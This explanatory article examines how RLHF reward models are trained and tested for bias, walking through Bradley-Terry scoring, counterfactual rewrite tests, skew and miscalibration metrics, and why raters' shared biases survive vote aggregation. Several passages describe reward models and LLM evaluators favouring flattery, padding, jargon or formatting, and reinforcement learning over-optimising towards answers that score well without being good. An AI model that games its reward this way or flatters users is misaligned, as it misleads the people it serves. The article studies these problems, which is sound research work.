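# When Human Raters Share the Biases of Reward Models

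## How reward models are trained and tested for bias

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. Companies that build chatbots use this score in training as a cheap substitute for a person's opinion of each answer. The reward model learns from raters, usually paid crowdworkers but sometimes ordinary users, who compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. It is trained to give the chosen answer the higher score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

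Because the reward model's score guides training, researchers test which features of an answer raise it. A feature is any property that can be described, such as length, bullet points or a confident tone. A test may find that the reward model prefers long answers, but the raters may have preferred them too, which makes it much less clear whether the preference is a fault.

### From choices to scores

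The rater's task varies slightly between projects. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for answer A, through a tie, to a strong preference for answer B, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Most projects then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a record of which answer the rater chose, called the preference label.

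Lambert treats OpenAI's recipe as canonical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields many labels, because four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high, though it means that two trained people chose differently more than a quarter of the time.

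Labels also depend on what the developers told the raters to value. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations. Labels are also relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense and that both answers in a pair can be wrong.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They fit it to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula gives the probability that a rater chooses A:

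$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula then predicts that a rater will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the labels until that average stops falling.

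The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score gap. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 78% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by $\ln(0.78/0.22)$, or about 1.27 points. The gap is the same whether the raters valued the extra explanation or mistook length for care, because the labels record only which answer they chose.

### From scores to a trained language model

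The simplest use of a finished reward model is to have a language model write several answers to one question and keep the top-scoring one, a method that goes by the name of best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

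$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the language model now gives that answer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. An answer that the earlier model would rarely have written needs a much higher score to be worth producing. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, the drift towards answers that score well without being good.

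Selecting answers by reward score can strengthen a mild preference. If a longer answer scores 1.27 points higher than a shorter one, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will still choose the shorter answer 22 times in 100. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it would always choose the longer of the two.

### Changing one feature at a time

It is hard to tell whether a reward model rewards a particular feature, such as length. Long answers may score higher on average than short ones because they are also better researched or contain fewer spelling mistakes. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that should differ only in the feature being tested. They usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change more than they asked for.

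Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a remedy, which is to rewrite twice. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Take an answer from the collection, say a plain paragraph on the benefits of exercise.
2. Have a language model rewrite it with more of the feature, for instance as a bulleted list, and change nothing else.
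3. Have the same language model turn that list back into plain prose, again changing nothing else.
4. Score the two rewrites with the reward model and compare them. The original answer plays no further part.

The rewriter has now processed both remaining versions, so the side effects of rewriting change both scores by about the same amount and cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

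Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One misspelled review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a rewrite that made it begin with a consonant, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. But it still scored −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. The two-point difference came from the spelling, which the rewriter (OpenAI's GPT-4o) had corrected in the first rewrite without being asked. Across all the reviews, the double rewrite put the vowel's effect near zero regardless of how many mistakes the researchers added, while the single rewrite's error grew with the number of mistakes.

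Reber and colleagues also prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to or subtract from the score independently of the feature. On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with the double rewrite than with the cruder comparison of averages. The researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

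However, no amount of rewriting guarantees that a feature can be separated from content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same protocol and instructed GPT-4o to make answers longer but change nothing else. In their sample pair, the short version lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day, and the stress hormone cortisol. Some of this is padding but some is information, so a reader who preferred the long version would not obviously be wrong.

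### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues turn the scores into two percentages. Skew is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the reward model prefers (that is, scores higher) the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(r(R'_i) > r(R_i)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $R'_i$ is the version with more of the feature, and $R_i$ is the version with less. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model whose scores don't depend on the feature should have a skew near 50%. The raters' skew is calculated the same way from their choices.

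The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority of raters choose differently:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathbb{1}\left(r(R'_i) > r(R_i)\right) - h_i\,\right|$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if most raters preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 if they did not.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, collecting three human judgments on each of 100 answer pairs per feature. For four features, they recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each rater read the question and both answers, picked one or declared a tie, and wrote a short justification, in a task meant to take three to four minutes. The steps they list don't include checking facts. For the fifth feature, vagueness, the researchers labelled the pairs themselves because the questions often required specialist knowledge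 of language technology. The models disagreed with the majority human judgment on roughly 40% of pairs. In these results, "human preference" refers to crowdworkers' judgments for four features and experts' judgments for vagueness.

### What the test leaves open

A test of this kind can show that a feature changes the score, but not whether it should. Researchers decide that at different points in their work. *DynaCF* (2026), which describes a way of training reward models to rely less on surface cues, defines formatting, wordiness and tone as shortcuts from the outset. The method neutralises these features in the answer that raters chose and checks whether the reward model now ranks the unchanged rejected answer higher. Because the features are already defined as shortcuts, any such reversal counts as a sign of one.

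In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose behaviours that might explain a reward model's scores. To test a proposal, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, then check that the first score rises and the second falls. Even in their best configuration, fewer than half of the proposals passed in both directions. They look for biases only at the end, by picking out the behaviours that seem unrelated to the real quality of an answer, a judgment that can't be made from reward scores.

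The answer the reward model scores higher, the answer raters prefer, and the better answer may not be the same. Suppose, for example, that a test uses 100 counterfactual pairs that differ in how assertively the answer is worded, and that experts then take the time to check the content of both versions.

| Who chooses | Pairs in which they prefer the more assertive version | Distance from the reward model |
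|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80% | – |
| Raters (majority) | 78% | 2 points |
| Experts who check the content | 50% | 30 points |

Comparing the reward model with the experts would flag its preference for assertive wording, but comparing it with the raters would not, because a gap of two points in 100 pairs is too small to cause concern. The experts' 50% could mean that they judged the two versions equally good, or that assertive wording improved half of the answers and made the other half worse. In either case, a general preference for assertive wording is unjustified, and the raters are nearly as far from the experts as the model is. The model and the raters would then have a shared bias, meaning that both prefer a feature that does not make the answer better.

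The miscalibration rate is useful here because the reward model and the raters can have the same skew yet choose differently on individual pairs. With skews of 80% and 78%, they might disagree on as few as 2 or as many as 42 of every 100 pairs. But a low rate would only make the assertive wording look safer, and it would not change the figures in the experts' column.

Researchers disagree about how to read such a case. Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that a model's skew should ideally be close to the human one, which would make 80% against 78% a good result. Others object that agreement with raters cannot show that a feature deserves reward, because preference labels mix what people value with the mistakes they make. A third group looks for a standard other than preference. If a question has a checkable right answer, that answer can determine the label, called an answer-key label. Otherwise,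 researchers can use an expert label, from someone with the knowledge and time to check the content, or an adjudicated label, which they settle after the first judgments through a further step such as discussion or evidence checking.

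## The view that a preference raters share is not a bias

Researchers who take human preference as the reference consider a reward model biased only where it departs from the people whose choices it is supposed to predict. If 78% of raters choose the more assertive answer and the model scores it higher 80% of the time, they would say the model has done what its developers built it to do. They see a preference that raters share, whether for length, lists or a friendly tone, as part of what the model has to learn.

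### Why raters might be the right reference

The training loss supports this view. Suppose raters choose the list in 90% of pairs that differ only in formatting. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly has an average loss of about 0.33 on these pairs. If a researcher decides that formatting should not count and removes the gap between the two scores, the loss rises to 0.69, the same as for a model that gives every pair even odds. The corrected model is worse at predicting human choices, which is what it was trained to do.

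Answers are also meant to serve their readers, and a reader's own judgment is the best evidence for much of what makes an answer pleasant or convenient to read. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle and finds numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph has not made a mistake that an expert could correct.

If raters do not set the standard, then in practice researchers set it by deciding in advance what counts as a shortcut, as in *DynaCF*. Choosing a target skew of 50% is not neutral, because it means judging that the feature never helps. That judgment is plainly wrong when a question asks for a list. Researchers also disagree with one another about style, whereas anyone can check the result of a vote among a few hundred readers by repeating it.

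The view depends on raters choosing what readers would want after looking closely, because the test would miss an error that raters and the model share.

### Five features, 100 pairs each

Bharadwaj and colleagues apply this standard most fully. They study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (which they call sycophancy) and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Testing for flattery requires a user with an opinion, so they generated 100 questions that express one, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about research on language technology and generated 22 more.

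The researchers recruited 300 people for each of the first four features. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had approval rates of at least 99% on Prolific and had passed the site's assessment for AI tasks. Nobody could judge more than three pairs per feature, so no one person's taste could dominate. Participants earned one dollar per submission. The researchers asked them to attend closely to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which may have made them notice formatting more than an ordinary user would.

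The three authors who judged vagueness had already written that preferring vague answers to such questions would be a clear flaw, so the human standard for this feature was the researchers' own taste.

The researchers tested four reward models, two built on Google's Gemma and two on Meta's Llama. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM evaluators, which are general-purpose chatbots asked to pick the better of two answers.

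Contrary to the usual account of raters, they did not favor longer answers. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but the raters did so in only 33.7%. GPT-4o had lengthened these answers on instruction. The gap for jargon was similar, with the models preferring the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs and the raters in 20.9%. However, the jargon rewrite was meant for a technically proficient audience, and the raters were members of the public, so specialists' preferences might have been closer to the models'.

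Raters chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the LLM evaluators chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

Comparing a model with raters works well in cases like these because it exposes preferences that models have and people lack, without requiring anyone to define a good answer. It is also cheap. If each submission covered one judgment, 300 judgments per feature cost about $300 before fees. A developer who learns that a model rewards padding that readers dislike has a reason to fix the model, whatever the developer's view of shared biases.

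Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, between how much more of a feature one answer had than the other and whether it was chosen. The average across the five features was −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign is more informative than the ratio, because it shows that on average the human judges leaned slightly against these features while the models leaned moderately towards them. Lists were an exception among the human judges, who liked them a great deal.

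Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs with tied or fully split votes, which left only 89 pairs for length and 91 for jargon. The raters' 33.7% and 20.9% match 30 of 89 and 19 of 91, so these figures appear to exclude the pairs on which people had no clear preference.

### Who chose the answers in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the preferences of all four reward models to their shared training data, a public set of preference pairs called the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers was a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They attribute these choices to human annotators and suggest that the models amplify a mild human preference into a strong one.

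Most of those choices did not come from people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the source of every label in the collection:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule applied to labelled prompts and answers |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
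| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, another reward model |

Liu and colleagues list the annotator for WildGuardMix as "human", but no person compared the two answers in a pair. The dataset records whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as the preferred answer for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as the preferred one for harmless prompts. In the Magpie sets, ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

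Human judgments of quality decided the winner in the remaining 9% or so of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection, where the shares may differ slightly. If their sample of 2,500 was representative, about 220 of its pairs came from HelpSteer2, and the 65.5% figure for lists mainly reflects what ArmoRM scored highly.

This weakens the claim that the models amplified a human preference, because they may have copied much of it from another model. The jargon figures fit that reading, since the training labels leaned towards jargon while the raters on Prolific rejected it in four pairs out of five. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that raters notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers, and both explanations could be true.

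The way these four reward models were trained also complicates the argument from prediction. They learned mostly to predict ArmoRM, so their agreement with people has to be tested. Comparing them with raters is therefore more useful than it would be for a model trained wholly on human choices.

### How much agreement chance would produce

Reward models and raters seem to agree most closely on lists. Each preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and they disagreed on only 12.6% to 15%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret this as close alignment.

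But two judges who both nearly always choose the list will agree most of the time even if neither considers the question. If one chooses it with probability $p$ and the other, independently, with probability $q$, they disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

With both at 90%, that is 18%. The same formula puts the other features in perspective:

| Feature | Raters' skew | Reward models' skew | Disagreement expected by chance | Disagreement reported |
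|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | 89.5% | 18.8% | 12.6–15% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly lower | 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 48.5% | over 50% |

The evidence that the reward models can identify when readers would rather not have a list is limited to about three pairs more than chance would produce. Raters chose the plainer version in about 10 of the 95 list pairs with a clear majority. A model that also chose it 10 times, but at random, would match the raters' choice of the plainer version in about one pair. The disagreement rate of 12.6% means that the reward models matched it in about four.

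Even a model that always chose the list, regardless of the question, would disagree with the raters on only those 10 pairs, or 10.5%, a lower miscalibration rate than that of the reward models in the study. Its skew of 100% would indicate a problem, but would be only about 10 points higher than the raters' skew.

The pattern is reversed for flattery, where the reward models and raters had similar overall rates but made different choices on 40.6% of pairs. When raters split evenly, chance disagreement is 50% however often the model picks the flattering response, so the models were somewhat better than random here too. Disagreement was about a fifth lower than chance on flattery and between a fifth and a third lower on lists. The raw figure for lists was much lower, at 12.6%, mostly because nearly everyone chose the lists.

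Some of the disagreement on flattery also reflects division among the raters, since a fixed score cannot match every rater when their votes differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous panel as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds, so the lowest possible agreement is 66.7%. Agreement was 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. The agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only 19 of 85 flattery pairs and 14 of 89 length pairs, compared with 40 of 95 list pairs.

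For the list pairs, the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery from an answer instead of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, some of the "plain" versions may have kept their lists, and the study would not have isolated list formatting as intended.

### When a weaker preference counts as overcorrection

The choice of reference matters most when someone tries to repair a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label, so the new pairs showed the model an answer with the feature being rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, which for lists and jargon included some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs.

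The models' preference weakened for all five features. Changes are in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in reward models' skew | Change in disagreement with raters | 95% interval for change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
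| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the raters' fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. In a further run, the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together. This reduced the length skew from 60.1% to 45.2% and the jargon skew to just over 23%, close to the raters' 20.9%, but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. So a developer can remove much of the skew that raters don't share without much harm to the rest of the model.

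For lists and flattery, however, the paper calls the weaker preference overcorrection. The models had matched the raters on lists and were already below them on flattery, so any reduction moved them away from the raters. The skew for lists fell from 89.5% to about 79.5%, which is 10 points further from the raters but 10 points closer to 50%. Someone who thought a list should add nothing to a score would see that drop as an improvement. Retraining had a similar effect on jargon, and only the raters' votes made that change an improvement and the change for lists an error.

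The data don't show whether overcorrection occurred, because both intervals for the increase in disagreement include zero. The interval for length also includes zero, so agreement clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It improved most for vagueness, where the human reference was the panel of authors.

### Markdown and two readers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) uses the same standard to define bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". The strongest preference he found in LLM evaluators was for Markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. He tested for it with pairs that presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose.

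To find out whether the evaluators' preference was just good judgment about readability, Soumik had people read 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed as a user would see it, and say which version they would rather read and use. The readers were Soumik and two volunteers. Soumik excluded the second volunteer's responses because that volunteer picked the first answer shown in all 30 pairs. Since Soumik had shuffled the order, those responses came to 14 votes for Markdown and 16 for prose, which would seem balanced to anyone who didn't check the positions.

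The two remaining readers preferred Markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% together. Four of the five evaluators were well above that: Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (90%), Claude Sonnet 4 (83%) and Llama 3.3 (73%). The fifth, GPT-4o, was at 53%, so by Soumik's definition only the other four are biased.

With 60 verdicts, the human rate of 57% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43/60}$, or about 6.4 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 12.5, which Soumik rounds to 13. The true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, so the readers may have been indifferent to Markdown or liked it quite a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far outside that range. Llama's 73% is just above it, but has a margin of 16 points because it comes from only 30 verdicts.

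Llama's figure is misleading in another way. It chose prose in 3% of pairs, and in the other pairs where it didn't choose Markdown, it declared a tie, which neither reader did. When it did choose, it chose Markdown about 22 times out of 23. GPT-4o also declared some ties, and without them its rate is 57%, the same as the readers'.

A larger difficulty is that the margin of 12.5 points covers only how these two people's combined rate might vary over more pairs of the same kind. It gives almost no information about readers in general, who might differ from both. The two agreed on only 53% of pairs, and chance alone would have produced about 50%. One of them also knew what the study was meant to test. Soumik acknowledges that two readers is a small sample and recommends a larger study.

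He also reports that the preference depends on the subject. On his scale, where 1 means an evaluator always chose Markdown and 0 means no overall preference, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing. He acknowledges that the evaluators may be responding to a real advantage of Markdown in technical answers. The 57% is an average over subjects, so we can't tell from it whether readers make the same distinction.

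### Votes that went against length and formatting

Another way to use human preference is to keep only the votes that a liking for length or formatting cannot easily explain. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test this way from 140,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They first selected single-exchange English conversations with no code and a clear winner. From these they kept the pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much Markdown. Arena-StyleConflict is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs.

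An ordinary vote for a long, well-formatted answer could be due to its content or its appearance. In Arena-StyleConflict, a rater swayed by length or formatting would have voted the other way, so something else decided the vote. Often that was probably the content, but it could also have been a preference for short answers, a more flattering tone or a careless click. The votes are therefore not necessarily correct, but they are much harder to attribute to the biases that raters and reward models are thought to share.

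Five reward models, tested as released, agreed with these votes 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%. One of the five, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested, agreed 36.2% of the time. In about two-thirds of cases, the models gave a higher score to the longer answer that a person had rejected.

That figure exaggerates how far the models are from voters overall. Suppose 100 people vote on the same two answers and 60 choose the longer one. The test would keep only the other 40 votes, and a model that predicted the majority would get all of them wrong. The test also counts the shorter answer as correct in every pair, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. A low score shows that a model prefers longer or more heavily formatted answers where some voters did not, but we would need the discarded votes to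 tell whether it does so more than voters in general.

Liu, Miao and colleagues used the set to test a repair that changes only a reward model's final layer, which produces the score. The repair is meant to make the score depend less on features such as length and confidence. Average agreement rose to 50.8%, but any weakening of a preference for length would help on this test, so the results from training are more persuasive. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, once with an original reward model and once with the repaired version. The average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original, but only to 285 with the repaired version, and the quality rating was higher with the repaired version (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). A second language model trained the same way also gave shorter answers with the repaired version, and its quality rating barely changed.

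Those ratings came from an LLM evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5. LLM evaluators have repeatedly shown preferences that readers do not share, so if human preference is the standard, the ratings are provisional until readers have compared the answers themselves.

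## The view that agreement with raters cannot certify a feature

Developers commonly let people decide which text is good. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of using human feedback to improve language models, describes such feedback as the gold standard for many tasks. Critics accept that a reward model should serve its readers, but object that if it matches raters' votes, it may have learned the raters' mistakes along with their values.

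### Two causes, one number

A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula makes the objection precise. Suppose the chance that a rater prefers the version of an answer with more of some feature is

$$P=\sigma(\Delta q+b\,\Delta f),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the difference in real quality between the two versions, $\Delta f$ is the difference in the feature, and $b$ is the rater's bias. Quality covers anything that helps the reader, including ease of reading. The bias is the part of the feature's effect on the vote that does not come from helping the reader.

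When developers fit a reward model to these votes, the loss is lowest if the two scores differ by $\Delta q+b\,\Delta f$. A flexible enough model with enough labels therefore learns $b$ along with quality. It predicts the raters' votes as well as any model could, but it also rewards a feature that may be worthless.

The feature may also do some good. If each unit of it adds $v$ to quality, and $\Delta q_0$ is the rest of the quality difference, the formula becomes

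$$P=\sigma\big(\Delta q_0+(v+b)\,\Delta f\big)$$

The votes now depend on the real value and the bias only through their sum. Three quite different situations produce the same votes on pairs that differ by one unit of list formatting and nothing else:

| Situation | Real value $v$ | Bias $b$ | Chance that a rater picks the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists help, and raters judge them correctly | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
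| Lists make no difference, and raters overrate them | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lists make the answer worse, and raters overrate them more | −0.4 | 0.8 | 60% |

A million more votes would determine the sum of a list's real value and the raters' bias to about two decimal places, but not how much each contributes. Rewriting responses carefully so that only the list differs doesn't help either, because the same raters judge the list with the same bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the more general point that comparisons leave the true reward underdetermined at any sample size, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

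### Scoring a worthless feature

In the middle row, the two versions are equally good in every pair and $b$ is 0.4. The probability $p$ that a single rater prefers the version with the list is 60%, so the probability that a majority of three prefers it is $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, or 65%. A reward model that has learned $b$ exactly scores the version with the list 0.4 points higher in every pair, so it always prefers that version. Its miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which it disagrees with the majority, is therefore 35%.

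A reward model with no bias would give the two versions nearly equal scores, and trivial differences would decide between them. It would pick the list about half the time and disagree with the raters on 50% of pairs. The biased model gets the better result, and its lead grows as the tester collects more votes:

| Votes per pair | Majority prefers the list | Miscalibration, biased model | Miscalibration, unbiased model |
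|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

With 101 votes per pair, the biased model looks almost perfectly calibrated, although the list is as useless as it was with one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that an ideal preference model would have a miscalibration rate of zero and a skew close to the human one. A model that has copied these raters exactly achieves neither, which is another reason the 35% is hard to interpret. Its score is fixed, so it picks the list every time, while a panel of three raters picks the list in some pairs and the prose in others.

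The same mismatch makes the model's preference look stronger than it is. The model's skew is 100% and the majority's is 65%, even though the model's gap of 0.4 points corresponds exactly to the 60:40 odds of a single vote. This comparison could explain some of the apparent amplification of mild human preferences, but it would not explain the results for length and jargon. If the versions were equally good, a model that had learned exactly how much the Prolific raters disliked these features would have preferred the longer or more technical version less often than the raters did, but the reward models preferred it more often.

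A tester can avoid the mismatch by comparing probabilities instead of choices. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 0.4-point gap into a 60% probability of preferring the list, which equals the share of individual votes for it. Agreement is then perfect even though the list is worthless.

All of this assumes that the two versions in every pair are equally good, which is rarely true of real rewrites. Suppose the version with the list is better by 2 points in a third of pairs, equal in a third and worse by 2 points in the rest. With three raters per pair, the biased model's miscalibration rate falls to 15% and the unbiased model's to 20%. Both models choose correctly whenever quality differs, and the raters mostly do too, so the models' rates differ only because of the equal pairs. A test with 100 pairs could easily miss a difference of five percentage points.

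The bias looks minor in such a test because it changes the reward model's choice only when the list version is equally good or worse by less than 0.4 points. It can have a larger effect in reinforcement learning, where a language model can add a list to almost any answer and gain 0.4 points each time.

A reward model may also disagree with raters because it is right. If the version with the list is worse by 0.2 points, the raters' bias outweighs the difference, and a majority of three raters prefers the worse version 57% of the time. A model that always picks the better version therefore disagrees with the raters on 57% of these pairs, while the biased model, which always picks the worse version, disagrees on 43%. Ranking the two by miscalibration would favor the biased model.

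### Why more raters do not help

People usually collect more votes because they expect individual mistakes to cancel out. If three raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters is almost always right.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) refined this idea for medical records, showing how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Researchers now use the method widely on crowdworkers' labels. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each rater departs from that guess. It then gives more weight to the raters who seem reliable, revises the labels and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

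*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) writes out the assumption that makes this possible. Once the true label is fixed, the probability of a whole set of votes is the product of the probabilities of the single votes:

$$P(\text{votes}\mid\text{truth})=\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(\text{vote}_m\mid\text{truth})$$

Under this model, one rater's mistake on a pair does not help predict whether the next rater will make it too. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) acknowledges that the model simplifies reality but calls it a workhorse of the field.

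A shared bias violates the assumption, because the feature that misleads one rater also misleads the others. Suppose nine raters always choose the answer with the more confident tone, and that answer is the better one in 70% of pairs but contains a serious error in the other 30%. Each rater is right on 70% of pairs, and because they always agree, their majority is also right on 70%, however many such raters are added. The Dawid-Skene method would estimate an error rate of zero for all nine. If a tenth rater checked the facts and was right every time, the method would estimate that rater's error rate at 30%.

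The product formula also produces far too much confidence here. Nine unanimous votes from independent raters who are right 70% of the time give odds of $(0.7/0.3)^9$, about 2,050 to 1, that the chosen answer is better. If all nine make the same mistakes, their votes are only as informative as one vote, and the odds are 2.3 to 1.

Agreement rates are just as ambiguous with real raters. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair has one better answer, and all contractors are equally accurate and err independently, this figure fits an accuracy of either 84% or 16%. Everyone picks 84%, which assumes that the contractors do better than chance. If their errors may not be independent, their average accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. Two contractors who agreed could both be right or both be wrong, but in the 27.4% of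 cases where they disagreed, at least one was wrong, which sets the upper limit.

Most real panels fall between full independence and complete duplication. Survey statisticians estimate what $K$ correlated votes are worth with

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models, each acting as a judge, was worth about two independent votes, and that the best single model outperformed the panel. By this formula, two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited panel is worth fewer than 2.3 votes. Language models may be an extreme case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share pretraining data, model families and later training. But raters have things in common too,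 such as the instructions, the screening test and a few minutes per task.

Better statistics can recover some of the loss. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a case in which every judge does better than a coin toss, but the judges are sometimes wrong together. They prove that a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, because it treats a near-unanimous wrong vote as strong evidence. A method that accounts for the dependence between votes approaches zero error. Their own method also beat the classical ones on three real tasks with six language models as judges. It gives less weight to redundant votes or uses information in the pattern of agreement. Neither would help with the nine raters above, because they cast identical votes on every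 pair.

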